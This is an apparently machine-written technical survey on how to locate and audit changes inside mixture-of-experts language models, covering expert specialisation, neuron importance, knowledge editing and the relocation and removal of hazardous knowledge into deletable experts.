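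They applied both to 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. If tracing shows where a fact should be edited, edits at a given layer should succeed best for the facts with the strongest tracing effect there. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent.

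ROME's success rate was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing still explained little when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used a different model, dataset and tracing method. Across four editing methods and other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts, the tracing result never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation in success. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute.

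Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a stronger case against using edits as evidence of where a behaviour sits in a model. In a 7-billion-weight model with 1,024 attention heads, they used simple classifiers to find the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning attention across the whole model. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective on their own, and the classifiers had ranked none of those five highly.

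This objection applies less to transplants than to trained edits, because restoring an original expert puts back existing weights without searching for a change that works. But the fine-tune itself was a search. Wei and colleagues got similar mathematics scores in OLMoE whether they trained the busiest, random or least-used experts in each layer, so the publisher's choice of which experts to train can determine where a behaviour appears to be. A successful insertion test shows that the changed experts can produce the new behaviour, but not that the original model kept the corresponding behaviour in those experts, or that training could not have put the new one somewhere else.

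Every transplant therefore needs a control that swaps the same number of randomly chosen experts, preferably from the same layers and with similar changes in weight and expert utilisation. If restoring the 20 top-ranked experts recovers half the lost refusals and restoring 20 matched random experts does too, the ranking carries no information about refusal.

### What has followed since

Later work has both supported and limited Hase and colleagues' finding. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three wordings and located it at layers 16, 12 and 20. Some of the mismatch between tracing and editing may therefore come from unstable tracing, as well as from facts being editable in many places.

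Tracing and editing agree better when results are averaged over many facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared models that write from left to right with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both, tracing and editing pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that the layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits in models that process speech. These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who found the mismatch by comparing individual facts, because an average map can show the right region for facts in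 general and still be wrong about a particular one.

The type of locating method also matters. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that methods which track only the final answer often do no better than updating the whole model. They got better results by finding the feed-forward layers that look up a fact about a subject, as opposed to those that later turn the fact into an answer. For a set of facts about athletes, they trained classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the hidden state at each layer, and picked the layers where accuracy rose steeply. Editing only those layers produced changes that held up better when they asked for the fact in multiple-choice form and when they tried to reteach the model the old answers.

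In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about invented authors. For the facts they later wanted to remove, they updated only a random tenth of the feed-forward value vectors (the directions that these blocks write into the hidden state), which fixed the location of those facts in advance. They then tried to remove the facts by training either the same tenth or a different random tenth. Across four removal methods and two models, training the same tenth did not reliably give a better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the others.

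*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence that location matters. The researchers confined the personal details of invented people to chosen weights in models of one and seven billion weights. Existing removal methods changed the right weights hardly more often than chance, with a best score of 0.515, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. A targeted method, which was given the location, scored 0.915. After further training on other invented people's details, fewer of the removed email addresses resurfaced from the model that had received the targeted edit.

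Lee and colleagues tested the model straight after removal, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether further training brought the information back. Location may matter little for stopping a model from giving an answer but more for making the change last. The evidence that it helps the change last is thinner, because the method that used the location also had a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, whereas Lee and colleagues varied only the location. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, the best existing method resisted recovery just as well. Both studies used models without experts, so neither shows whether restoring the right experts in a mixture-of-experts model would make a repaired behaviour harder to undo.

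## Is a single expert the right unit for such a map?

A grid with one cell per expert is easiest to read if each expert does one job, because a coloured cell then indicates a change in that job. If an expert does dozens of unrelated things, an auditor can't tell from the colour which of them changed, and a change in any one of them may leave the cell pale. Researchers disagree about which description fits real models, partly because some study which tokens an expert receives and others study what it adds to the hidden state.

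### The case that experts have jobs

Herbst and colleagues started with the neurons inside experts. A neuron here is one entry of the vector $\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x$, and it writes to the expert's output along one column of $W_{\text{down}}$. In ordinary feed-forward blocks, a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. To see whether this also holds in experts, they tested 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained classifiers that could read only 1 to 64 neurons. In experts, a classifier reading one neuron often did almost as well as one reading 64, while in dense models, which have no experts, it did much worse. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many weights per token.

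The test somewhat favours experts. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert, and a model with a thousand experts has many more candidates than one with a few dozen feed-forward blocks. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already sorted the tokens to some extent.

They then labelled whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 passages in which it added most to the hidden state and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model used that description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. For most experts in the tested layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the F1 score was above 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Many labels describe narrow operations, such as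 closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the endings of chemical names. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small tasks rather than in subjects such as biology or in particular tokens.

Herbst and colleagues checked that the labels describe what experts do to the output by having a language model write 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should make more likely. Usually the expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the target word's score, or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80 per cent of the time. The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token in each layer, so any selected expert that favours the target word will be in the top eight.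 The contributions are also estimates of each expert's direct effect on the output, and the researchers didn't switch any experts off.

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) studied routing in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and in two Mixtral models. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, in either the same sense or different senses. They counted how many experts processed the word in both sentences and corrected for the overlap expected by chance. The overlap was lower when the senses differed, so routing depends on more than the word itself. This gap was statistically significant in all three models and largest in R1. Olson and colleagues note that the larger gap in R1 could be due to its 256 experts per layer, compared with Mixtral's eight, or to its training.

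The most detailed evidence for distinct jobs comes from what experts add to the hidden state. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's output as a small number of active features, chosen from a very large learned set, about a million in this case. Since the layer's output is a sum over experts, the activation of each active feature splits exactly into their contributions:

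$$f = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\; v \cdot E_i(x) + b$$

where $v$ is the direction the autoencoder reads for that feature and $b$ is a constant. In the middle one of the three layers, the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions on average, although the largest routing weight averaged only 0.23. About 62 per cent of the features had exactly one expert that regularly supplied at least a fifth of their activation.

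Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe a sample of each expert's main features, then judge how many fitted a theme:

| Expert's apparent job | Its features on that theme | Other experts' features on that theme |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These are hand-picked examples from one layer, and the percentages weight rare and common features equally. Some experts were less coherent, such as one that combined algorithms and data structures with exercise and health.

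### The case that routing follows tokens and hidden states

When Jiang and colleagues examined Mixtral in 2024, they found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed its tokens. The developers of OpenMoE, another early open model, found a similar result for topics, languages and tasks. According to Olson and colleagues' summary, the OpenMoE team found that experts specialised only in particular tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs. On this view, an expert mostly handles a particular set of words.

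Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, make a more general argument. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $R$, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. They prove a bound on the difference:

$$\lVert R(h_i-h_j)\rVert \le \lVert R\,\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert + \lVert R(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two tokens, and $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most. The last term covers the remaining directions and is usually small. The bound still allows tokens with very different hidden states to get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found both patterns in five models. They conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states and is at least as hard to explain as that arrangement.

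Their examples show that human categories can be poor predictors of routing. They ran 60 models' written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different writers shared about 60 per cent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one writer. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a hard exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the model's prediction loss by less than 10 per cent on prompts from four subjects, but by much more on text that included answers. A routing map of that model made from prompts alone would therefore reveal little about its last layers.

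The same experiments count against the older view that experts simply follow tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, the word "apple" used mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that OpenMoE's token-level pattern came from too little training. Their argument still allows for experts with distinct jobs, because hidden states carry meaning, so a router that sorts by them can end up sorting by subject. They found that texts from a mathematics collection and from general web pages differed more in both their hidden states and the experts they used. But an auditor can't treat a routing change as proof that an expert's job changed, since the fine-tune may only have moved the hidden states.

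Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that experts specialise, but not in a single subject each. There are far more fine-grained topics than experts, so every expert must cover several. They argue that training tends to put unrelated topics together, since topics that rarely appear in the same text interfere less. For each expert in one late layer of OLMoE and one of GPT-OSS-20B, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted its selection, and they sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for random features and the one group predicted for a single-subject expert. One expert was selected for both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. The one-group prediction is strict, since a broad subject such as programming could cover several of the 50 groups.

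Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, which scored 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE, far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues had reported for most experts. The scores aren't comparable because half the passages in the original test were positive, against 15 per cent in the new one. Answering "active" every time would give an F1 of 0.67 in the original test and 0.26 in the new one. Herbst and colleagues also drew their positive passages from those where the expert contributed most, so their labels may be accurate for an expert's strongest contributions and still miss much of what it usually does. Lasy and colleagues' own method, which lists an expert's features separately before summarising them, scored 0.49 and 0.60 in the new test.

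### Important neurons and where they sit

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation among neurons, without assuming that the boundaries between experts matter. They score the importance of neuron $j$ on a text as

$$I_j = \lVert w_j\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_j(t)\big)^2}$$

where $a_j(t)$ is the neuron's value on token $t$, $p(t)$ is its expert's routing weight, as before, and $w_j$ is the neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The product $p(t)a_j(t)w_j$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output, so $I_j$ combines the lengths of these vectors over the whole text. A neuron scores highly if the router often selects its expert with a large weight, if it responds strongly, or if its column is long. The score doesn't take into account what the vector does later in the model.

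They applied it to six models and nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, mostly in both free-form and multiple-choice versions. For each kind they drew two separate sets of 64 documents, and selected the most important 6.25 per cent of the neurons in each layer on each set. In Qwen3-30B-A3B that is 6,144 of 98,304 neurons per layer. The table gives the percentage of selected neurons that two sets shared:

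| Model | Same kind of text | Different kinds | Different kinds, if neuron order within experts were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 48.5% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 39.9% |

The important neurons depend heavily on the kind of text. They overlap by 58 to 74 per cent within a domain and by 15 to 24 per cent across domains, compared with about 6 per cent for random selection.

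The last column tests whether routing alone could explain the difference. Suppose the neurons in an expert had the same order of importance for every subject, and subjects differed only in how much they used each expert. If an expert's top 300 neurons were selected for code and its top 100 for medicine, all 100 would be among the 300. The actual overlap was well below this level in every model, so code and medicine often use different neurons inside the same expert.

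Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test for token identity by recalculating the scores using only the 6 to 11 token types (depending on the model) that occurred in every kind of text. The overlap between different domains rose, from 24 to 48 per cent in OLMoE, so common words account for some of the sharing. But 74 to 91 per cent of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained, so the models use different neurons for the same words in different subjects.

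Zhou and colleagues also set a domain's most important 10 per cent of neurons to zero. Without their code neurons, all six models scored at most 0.4 per cent on two programming tests, where the intact models had scored between 29 and 98 per cent. Removing a random 10 per cent lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test. They tested these models only on the matching domain, so the results show that the models need these neurons for code, but not that the neurons are used only for code.

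These findings explain much of the evidence on both sides. The top tenth of experts in a layer hold 42 to 74 per cent of a domain's important neurons. The router also tends to send a domain's tokens to the experts that hold a disproportionate share of the neurons selected for that domain alone (median correlation 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model). An analyst can therefore find a "code expert" by counting tokens. But the same expert usually holds important neurons for other domains too, as Lasy and colleagues' mixed experts would suggest, and expert utilisation alone can't separate the domains' neurons.

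### What changes during training

Zhou and colleagues then followed neuron importance through training. For each pair of successive checkpoints, they ranked all the neurons in a layer by importance on the same text and correlated the two rankings. They did the same for experts, using the sum of each expert's neuron scores. The table gives median correlations for the stages after pre-training in OLMoE and in Instella, another open family:

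| Stage | OLMoE: neurons | OLMoE: experts | Instella: neurons | Instella: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Preference tuning to final model | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Most of the post-training change happens in the first step, supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages barely change either ranking. The small changes in Instella's later stages also had little consistent direction when Zhou and colleagues measured them on different text. An auditor who compares a base model with its finished chat version mostly sees the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, OLMoE's refusal scores rose with instruction tuning and hardly changed with preference tuning. But none of the test texts consisted of harmful requests, and a correlation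 over tens of thousands of neurons can stay near 1 even if a few neurons that matter for refusal change rank.

Pre-training changed neurons more than it changed experts. Between successive checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.939 for neurons and 0.990 for experts in OLMoE, and 0.842 for neurons and 0.916 for experts in OpenMoE. Over all of pre-training, the average neuron correlation fell to 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

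To see whether neurons can reorganise while routing stays stable, Zhou and colleagues searched for cases where at most 5 per cent of the routing load had moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. Each case compares two checkpoints on one layer and one kind of text. They found 240 cases in OLMoE and 27 in OpenMoE, and 209 and 22 of these met both conditions again on new text. In all 267 cases, more of the change came from importance moving between neurons in the same expert than between experts. The search shows that neurons can reorganise while routing stays stable, but it provides little evidence of how common this is, because they selected the cases for small routing shifts and large neuron changes. The cases make up only 4 per cent of the OLMoE comparisons and 10 per cent of the OpenMoE ones.

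### A cell that stays blank

To separate the two kinds of change, let $m$ be an expert's share of the layer's total importance and $q_j$ be neuron $j$'s share of the expert's importance. The neuron's share of the layer is $mq_j$, and its change splits exactly into

$$\Delta(mq_j) = \Delta m\;\bar q_j + \bar m\;\Delta q_j$$

where the bars mark averages of the two versions. A map with one cell per expert shows only $\Delta m$. Suppose an expert has four neurons and supplies 2 per cent of its layer's importance both before and after a fine-tune:

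| Neuron | Importance before | Importance after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The expert's total importance is 10 in both versions, so its cell is blank on a map of changes in importance, even though 80 per cent of that importance has moved to other neurons in the expert. If neuron 1 writes along a direction that makes a refusal more likely and neuron 4 writes along one that makes it less likely, the model could behave very differently.

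The other maps may not help. If the router still sends the expert the same tokens, the expert's cell on the routing map is also blank. After an attention-only fine-tune, its cell on the weight map is blank too, although a new hidden state can activate different neurons in the unchanged expert.

An analyst can keep the grid of layers and experts and add a second panel, coloured by the turnover inside each expert:

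$$\tfrac12\sum_j \lvert q'_j - q_j\rvert$$

where $q'_j$ is the neuron's share in the changed model. The value runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.8 in the example. A cell that is pale in the first panel and dark in the second marks an expert that has changed internally.

### When to map neurons, and what it costs

Experts are still the practical unit for a first pass, because they are few enough to display and test, and replacing one is a well-defined operation. Removing whole experts also worked reasonably well in Zhou and colleagues' own pruning experiments. When they removed a quarter of the neurons from GLM-4.7-Flash, one version of their neuron method kept an average test score of 71.9, against 69.0 for an established method that removes whole experts (the intact model scored 74.7). With half removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, the whole-expert method preserved 77 per cent of the model's performance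 on average, and the best neuron version preserved 61 per cent.

Mapping neurons is useful when the behaviour has changed but the expert map shows no change, or when a transplant has identified an expert and the auditor needs to know which of its functions changed. It also helps with weight maps. Suppose a fine-tune changes 8 of an expert's 768 neurons by 30 per cent and none of the others. If the neurons have equal norms, the relative difference of the whole expert is $30\% \times \sqrt{8/768}$, or about 3 per cent, the same as for a uniform 3 per cent change. Comparing the weights neuron by neuron distinguishes the two cases and requires no input text. The weights to compare for each neuron are one row in the gate matrix, one row in the up matrix and one column in the down matrix.

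Measuring neuron importance requires text but not much computing. Zhou and colleagues used 1,152 documents of at most 2,048 tokens for each model and ran each model on a single GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the result is 4.7 million scores for each kind of text, instead of 6,144 expert cells. Each set of scores takes up about 19 megabytes in 32-bit numbers.

The larger difficulty is interpreting and testing the scores. With so many neurons, a test that wrongly flags one unchanged neuron in a thousand would flag about 4,700 of them. The choice of documents also affects the results more for neurons than for experts. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 64 documents with 64 others of the same kind, about a third of the top neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B were different, so any neurons that stand out need checking on a second set. Switching off each neuron in turn on 200 prompts would require more than 900 million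 answers, so neurons have to be tested in groups, preferably inside experts that a transplant has already implicated. Experimenters can check the neuron comparison itself on models with planted behaviours, because they know what they changed.

Autoencoder features can be easier to interpret than neurons, but they require far more computation. Zhuo and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of three of the model's 48 layers and computed their statistics on 1.5 billion tokens. An autoencoder trained on the original model may also reconstruct the changed model's outputs less accurately, so an analyst would have to measure its error on both versions before comparing their features.

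## What do the maps show when the change is known in advance?

Every map of an unfamiliar fine-tune has some darkest cells, and an auditor can't tell from the map alone whether those experts are the ones that matter. When the change is known in advance, the analyst can check the map against a record of what the developers changed. If training altered 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts and 14 of them appear among the 20 darkest cells, those cells include 70 per cent of the changed experts and six false positives.

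A weight map usually correctly shows which experts changed, because an untouched expert gives a difference of zero. It is harder to tell whether the map also identifies the experts that a behaviour depends on. Evidence comes from knowledge edits, models whose developers put hazardous knowledge in a chosen place, and models trained to have a hidden behaviour or to forget a subject. Most of the researchers weren't testing maps, but their methods determine much of what a map would show.

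### Editing facts

Editing methods treat a feed-forward block's down-projection matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector of neuron activations, which might encode "the capital of France". Multiplying it by the matrix gives the value, a vector that pushes the model towards "Paris". To change the answer, these methods look for a small change to the matrix that gives this key a new value and leaves the values of other keys alone.

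A mixture-of-experts layer has one such memory per expert, and its output mixes the values from several. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, therefore solve for all the experts' changes together:

$$\min_{\{\Delta_n\}}\; \sum_{i\in\mathcal{E}}\Big\lVert \sum_n p_{i,n}(W_n+\Delta_n)k_{i,n}-v_i\Big\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{P}}\Big\lVert\sum_n p_{i,n}\Delta_n k_{i,n}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_n\lVert\Delta_n\rVert^2$$

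Here $W_n$ is the down-projection of expert $n$, $\Delta_n$ is the change to it, $k_{i,n}$ is the key that prompt $i$ produces in that expert, $p_{i,n}$ is the routing weight, and $v_i$ is the output that would produce the new answer. The first term rewards the right output on the facts to be edited, $\mathcal{E}$. The second penalises any change in output on the facts to be preserved, $\mathcal{P}$, and the third keeps each $\Delta_n$ small.

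Solving this in one step for Qwen3-30B-A3B would mean inverting a matrix with 98,304 rows, one for each neuron in the layer. Gu and colleagues instead update one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, so each matrix they invert has only 768 rows. They visit the experts in random order, skip those that the current facts don't activate, and find that six to ten passes are enough.

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, take a different shortcut. An algebraic identity turns the large matrix into one with a row per edited fact, so a batch of 50 facts needs only a 50-by-50 matrix. For a single fact, and without the preservation term, their solution reduces to

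$$\Delta_n=\frac{p_n}{\lambda+\sum_m p_m^2\lVert k_m\rVert^2}\;r\,k_n^{\top}$$

where $r$ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the current output. The formula determines what a weight map of one edit looks like. Experts that the router did not select have $p_n=0$ and stay exactly as they were. Each selected expert receives a rank-one change whose size is proportional to its routing weight times the length of its key. If the router selects two experts with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and their keys are equally long, the changes to their matrices have sizes in the ratio 7 to 3, and the first expert supplies about 84 per cent of the change in the layer's output.

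The colours therefore show which experts the router favoured for the edited prompt. They are not evidence that those experts held the old answer, because the method does not trace where that answer came from. Hase and colleagues found that, in models without experts, locating a fact does not show where best to edit it, and this applies here too.

### How far edits disturb routing

An edit changes the hidden state that reaches later routers, which may then select different experts. Gu and colleagues prevent most of these routing changes by constraining the update to each expert. They collect the keys that the preserved facts produce for that expert, find the directions in which those keys have almost no component, and restrict the update to those directions. The update is $\Delta_n=\hat\Delta_n P_n$, where $P_n$ projects onto those directions, so its product with every preserved key is almost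 exactly zero. The layer's output on the preserved facts, and everything later layers compute from it, therefore stays nearly the same.

They made 1,000 edits, in batches of 50, to Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows scores on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false replacements for real facts, in per cent:

| Model and method | New answer given | New answer given to paraphrases | Unrelated facts intact |
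|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before editing | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3, ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3, MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS, before editing | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS, MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

MoEEdit did little damage to unrelated facts in either model. However, GPT-OSS often failed to give the new answer when the question was reworded, so an audit that used only the original wording would overstate how well the edit worked. On a second dataset of question-and-answer facts, Qwen3 was correct on 41.3 per cent of the edited facts before editing, 6.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.5 per cent after MoEEdit.

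To measure routing, Gu and colleagues compared the sets of experts selected before and after editing, using Jaccard similarity (the experts the two sets share, divided by all the experts in either). They allowed MoEEdit to change layers 3 to 7 and confined the other methods to layer 7. The figures below are averages over layers 11 to 40 of Qwen3. The last column converts the similarity on edited facts into the approximate number of the eight selected experts that changed per token:

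| Method | Similarity on edited facts | Similarity on untouched facts | Experts replaced per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA (a LoRA variant) | 22.6% | 22.3% | 5.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 27.7% | 4.6 |
| UnKE (an editor built for dense models) | 47.1% | 45.2% | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 50.6% | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| MoEEdit without the projection | 73.4% | 73.4% | 1.2 |
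| MoEEdit | 88.2% | 88.6% | 0.5 |

A careful edit barely shows in a routing map. It shifts routing by half an expert per token, less than the 0.8 that Sakthivel and colleagues measured from storing the same model in 4 bits, though they used different text. The shift is also the same size on untouched facts as on edited ones, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell which facts had been edited.

The cruder methods have the opposite problem of changing routing in layers they did not edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of layer 7 alone replaced more than half of the selected experts in the layers above it, on facts the tuning was not meant to change. An auditor who saw only the routing map would find large changes across 30 layers and have no reason to suspect that all the altered weights were in layer 7.

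A weight map works better in both cases. For MoEEdit, it would show changes in at most 640 of Qwen3's 6,144 cells, all in five neighbouring rows, and only the experts' down-projections would differ. That is strong evidence of an edit, but an auditor could not read the edited facts from the map. The rank of the differences would also stop being informative after many edits, because 1,000 rank-one pieces can add up to a difference of nearly full rank.

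Maksimov and colleagues' method computes the update once, at the highest edited layer $L$, and applies it to each lower layer $\ell$ after dividing it by $L-\ell+1$. If layers 3 to 7 are edited, layer 7 receives the full update, layer 6 half of it and layer 3 a fifth. The weight map would show the same columns in every edited row, fainter in the lower layers, even though expert numbers are arbitrary and expert 17 in layer 3 has nothing to do with expert 17 in layer 7. Some of the coloured experts might never process the edited prompt. An auditor who recognised this pattern would know which kind of tool the publisher had used.

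The plain version of this recipe edited poorly. Maksimov and colleagues improved it by stacking the updates for a layer's experts into one three-dimensional block of numbers, with one dimension for the experts, and building that block from a small set of shared patterns (a Tucker decomposition). They report edit success, paraphrase scores and side effects comparable with those of strong existing editors, at up to six times the speed. The objective has no term for the router, so only the penalties on large updates and on changes to preserved facts protect routing. MoEEdit replaced more than twice as many experts per token without its projection than with it, so a method that relies on penalties alone may disturb routing more.

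### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

An edit gives a model one new fact, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge of a whole subject into experts that a developer can delete before publishing the model. They tested their method, REX, on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with biosecurity and cybersecurity as the subjects.

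REX begins by adding eight experts to every layer. Jin and colleagues measure each expert's utilisation on hazardous text and subtract its utilisation on general web text, because choosing by hazardous text alone would mostly pick experts that are heavily used on all text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, together with their router rows. They then multiply the weights of the eight originals by a fixed factor so that the originals compete less with the copies for hazardous tokens.

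The model next trains on both kinds of text, with attention, normalisation and the shared experts frozen. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, while both update the router. On general text, the software also stops the router from selecting the new experts, so the original experts process it without them. Any hazardous knowledge the original experts still hold gets no further training and fades. Two extra penalties steer hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep the new experts below the selection cut-off on general text.

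Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and apply a light cleanup called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains some of the remaining experts so that hazardous text produces hidden states close to a fixed random direction, while the hidden states for general text stay roughly the same.

They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of four-way multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent, and general knowledge with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The results for biology on Qwen3.5 were:

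| Version | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| REX, new experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Original with the cleanup only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| REX, new experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same version with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

The headline fall from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent therefore combines the effects of two operations. Deleting the new experts removed about 20 points, roughly a third of the original model's score above guessing, and the cleanup removed another 30. Putting the experts back into the cleaned model restored 48 points. Restoring them had a larger effect than deleting them because, after relocation, the new experts held enough of the knowledge to answer nearly all the questions, while the rest of the model still held enough to answer many of them.

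The same thing happened in Intern-S2. Deleting the new experts before cleanup lowered the score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while adding them to the cleaned model raised it from 29.6 to 61.9. As a control, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of original experts at random from Intern-S2, kept the new ones, and repeated this five times. The score stayed at 78.9 per cent on average, so the effect came from the chosen experts, not from the loss of eight experts per layer.

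An auditor could easily find these experts without being told where they are. Across the three models, their share of routing weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27 per cent before the training to 65–76 per cent after it, although they make up only 3 to 6 per cent of each layer's routed experts. Comparing utilisation on hazardous and general text would pick them out, and a deletion test with random controls would confirm that they matter. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the knowledge was nowhere else. Developers had tried hard to concentrate it in eight experts per layer, and the model still answered 62.9 per cent of the questions correctly without them.

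The separation in routing was weaker for cybersecurity. The new experts' share of hazardous tokens reached only 35 to 47 per cent, which Jin and colleagues attribute to less training text and a shorter training run. Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Cyber fell from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent.

The side effects were also uneven. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the score lost by the biology versions, so most of the damage was to related knowledge. In the cybersecurity version of Gemma, however, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 63.1 per cent, so deleting them caused just over half of the drop.

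An auditor who compared only the published version with the original would see little of this history. The experts where the knowledge was briefly concentrated have been deleted, so they have no cells in the map, and the published model has the same number of experts as the original. The weight map would show changes in the original experts, probably strongest in those that Jin and colleagues scaled down, and none in the attention matrices, which stayed frozen.

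### Does the knowledge come back?

To test relearning, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every version on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science material. The biology scores on Qwen3.5 were:

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the strongest of nine rival unlearning methods here | 44.1% | 78.3% |
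| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which were then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

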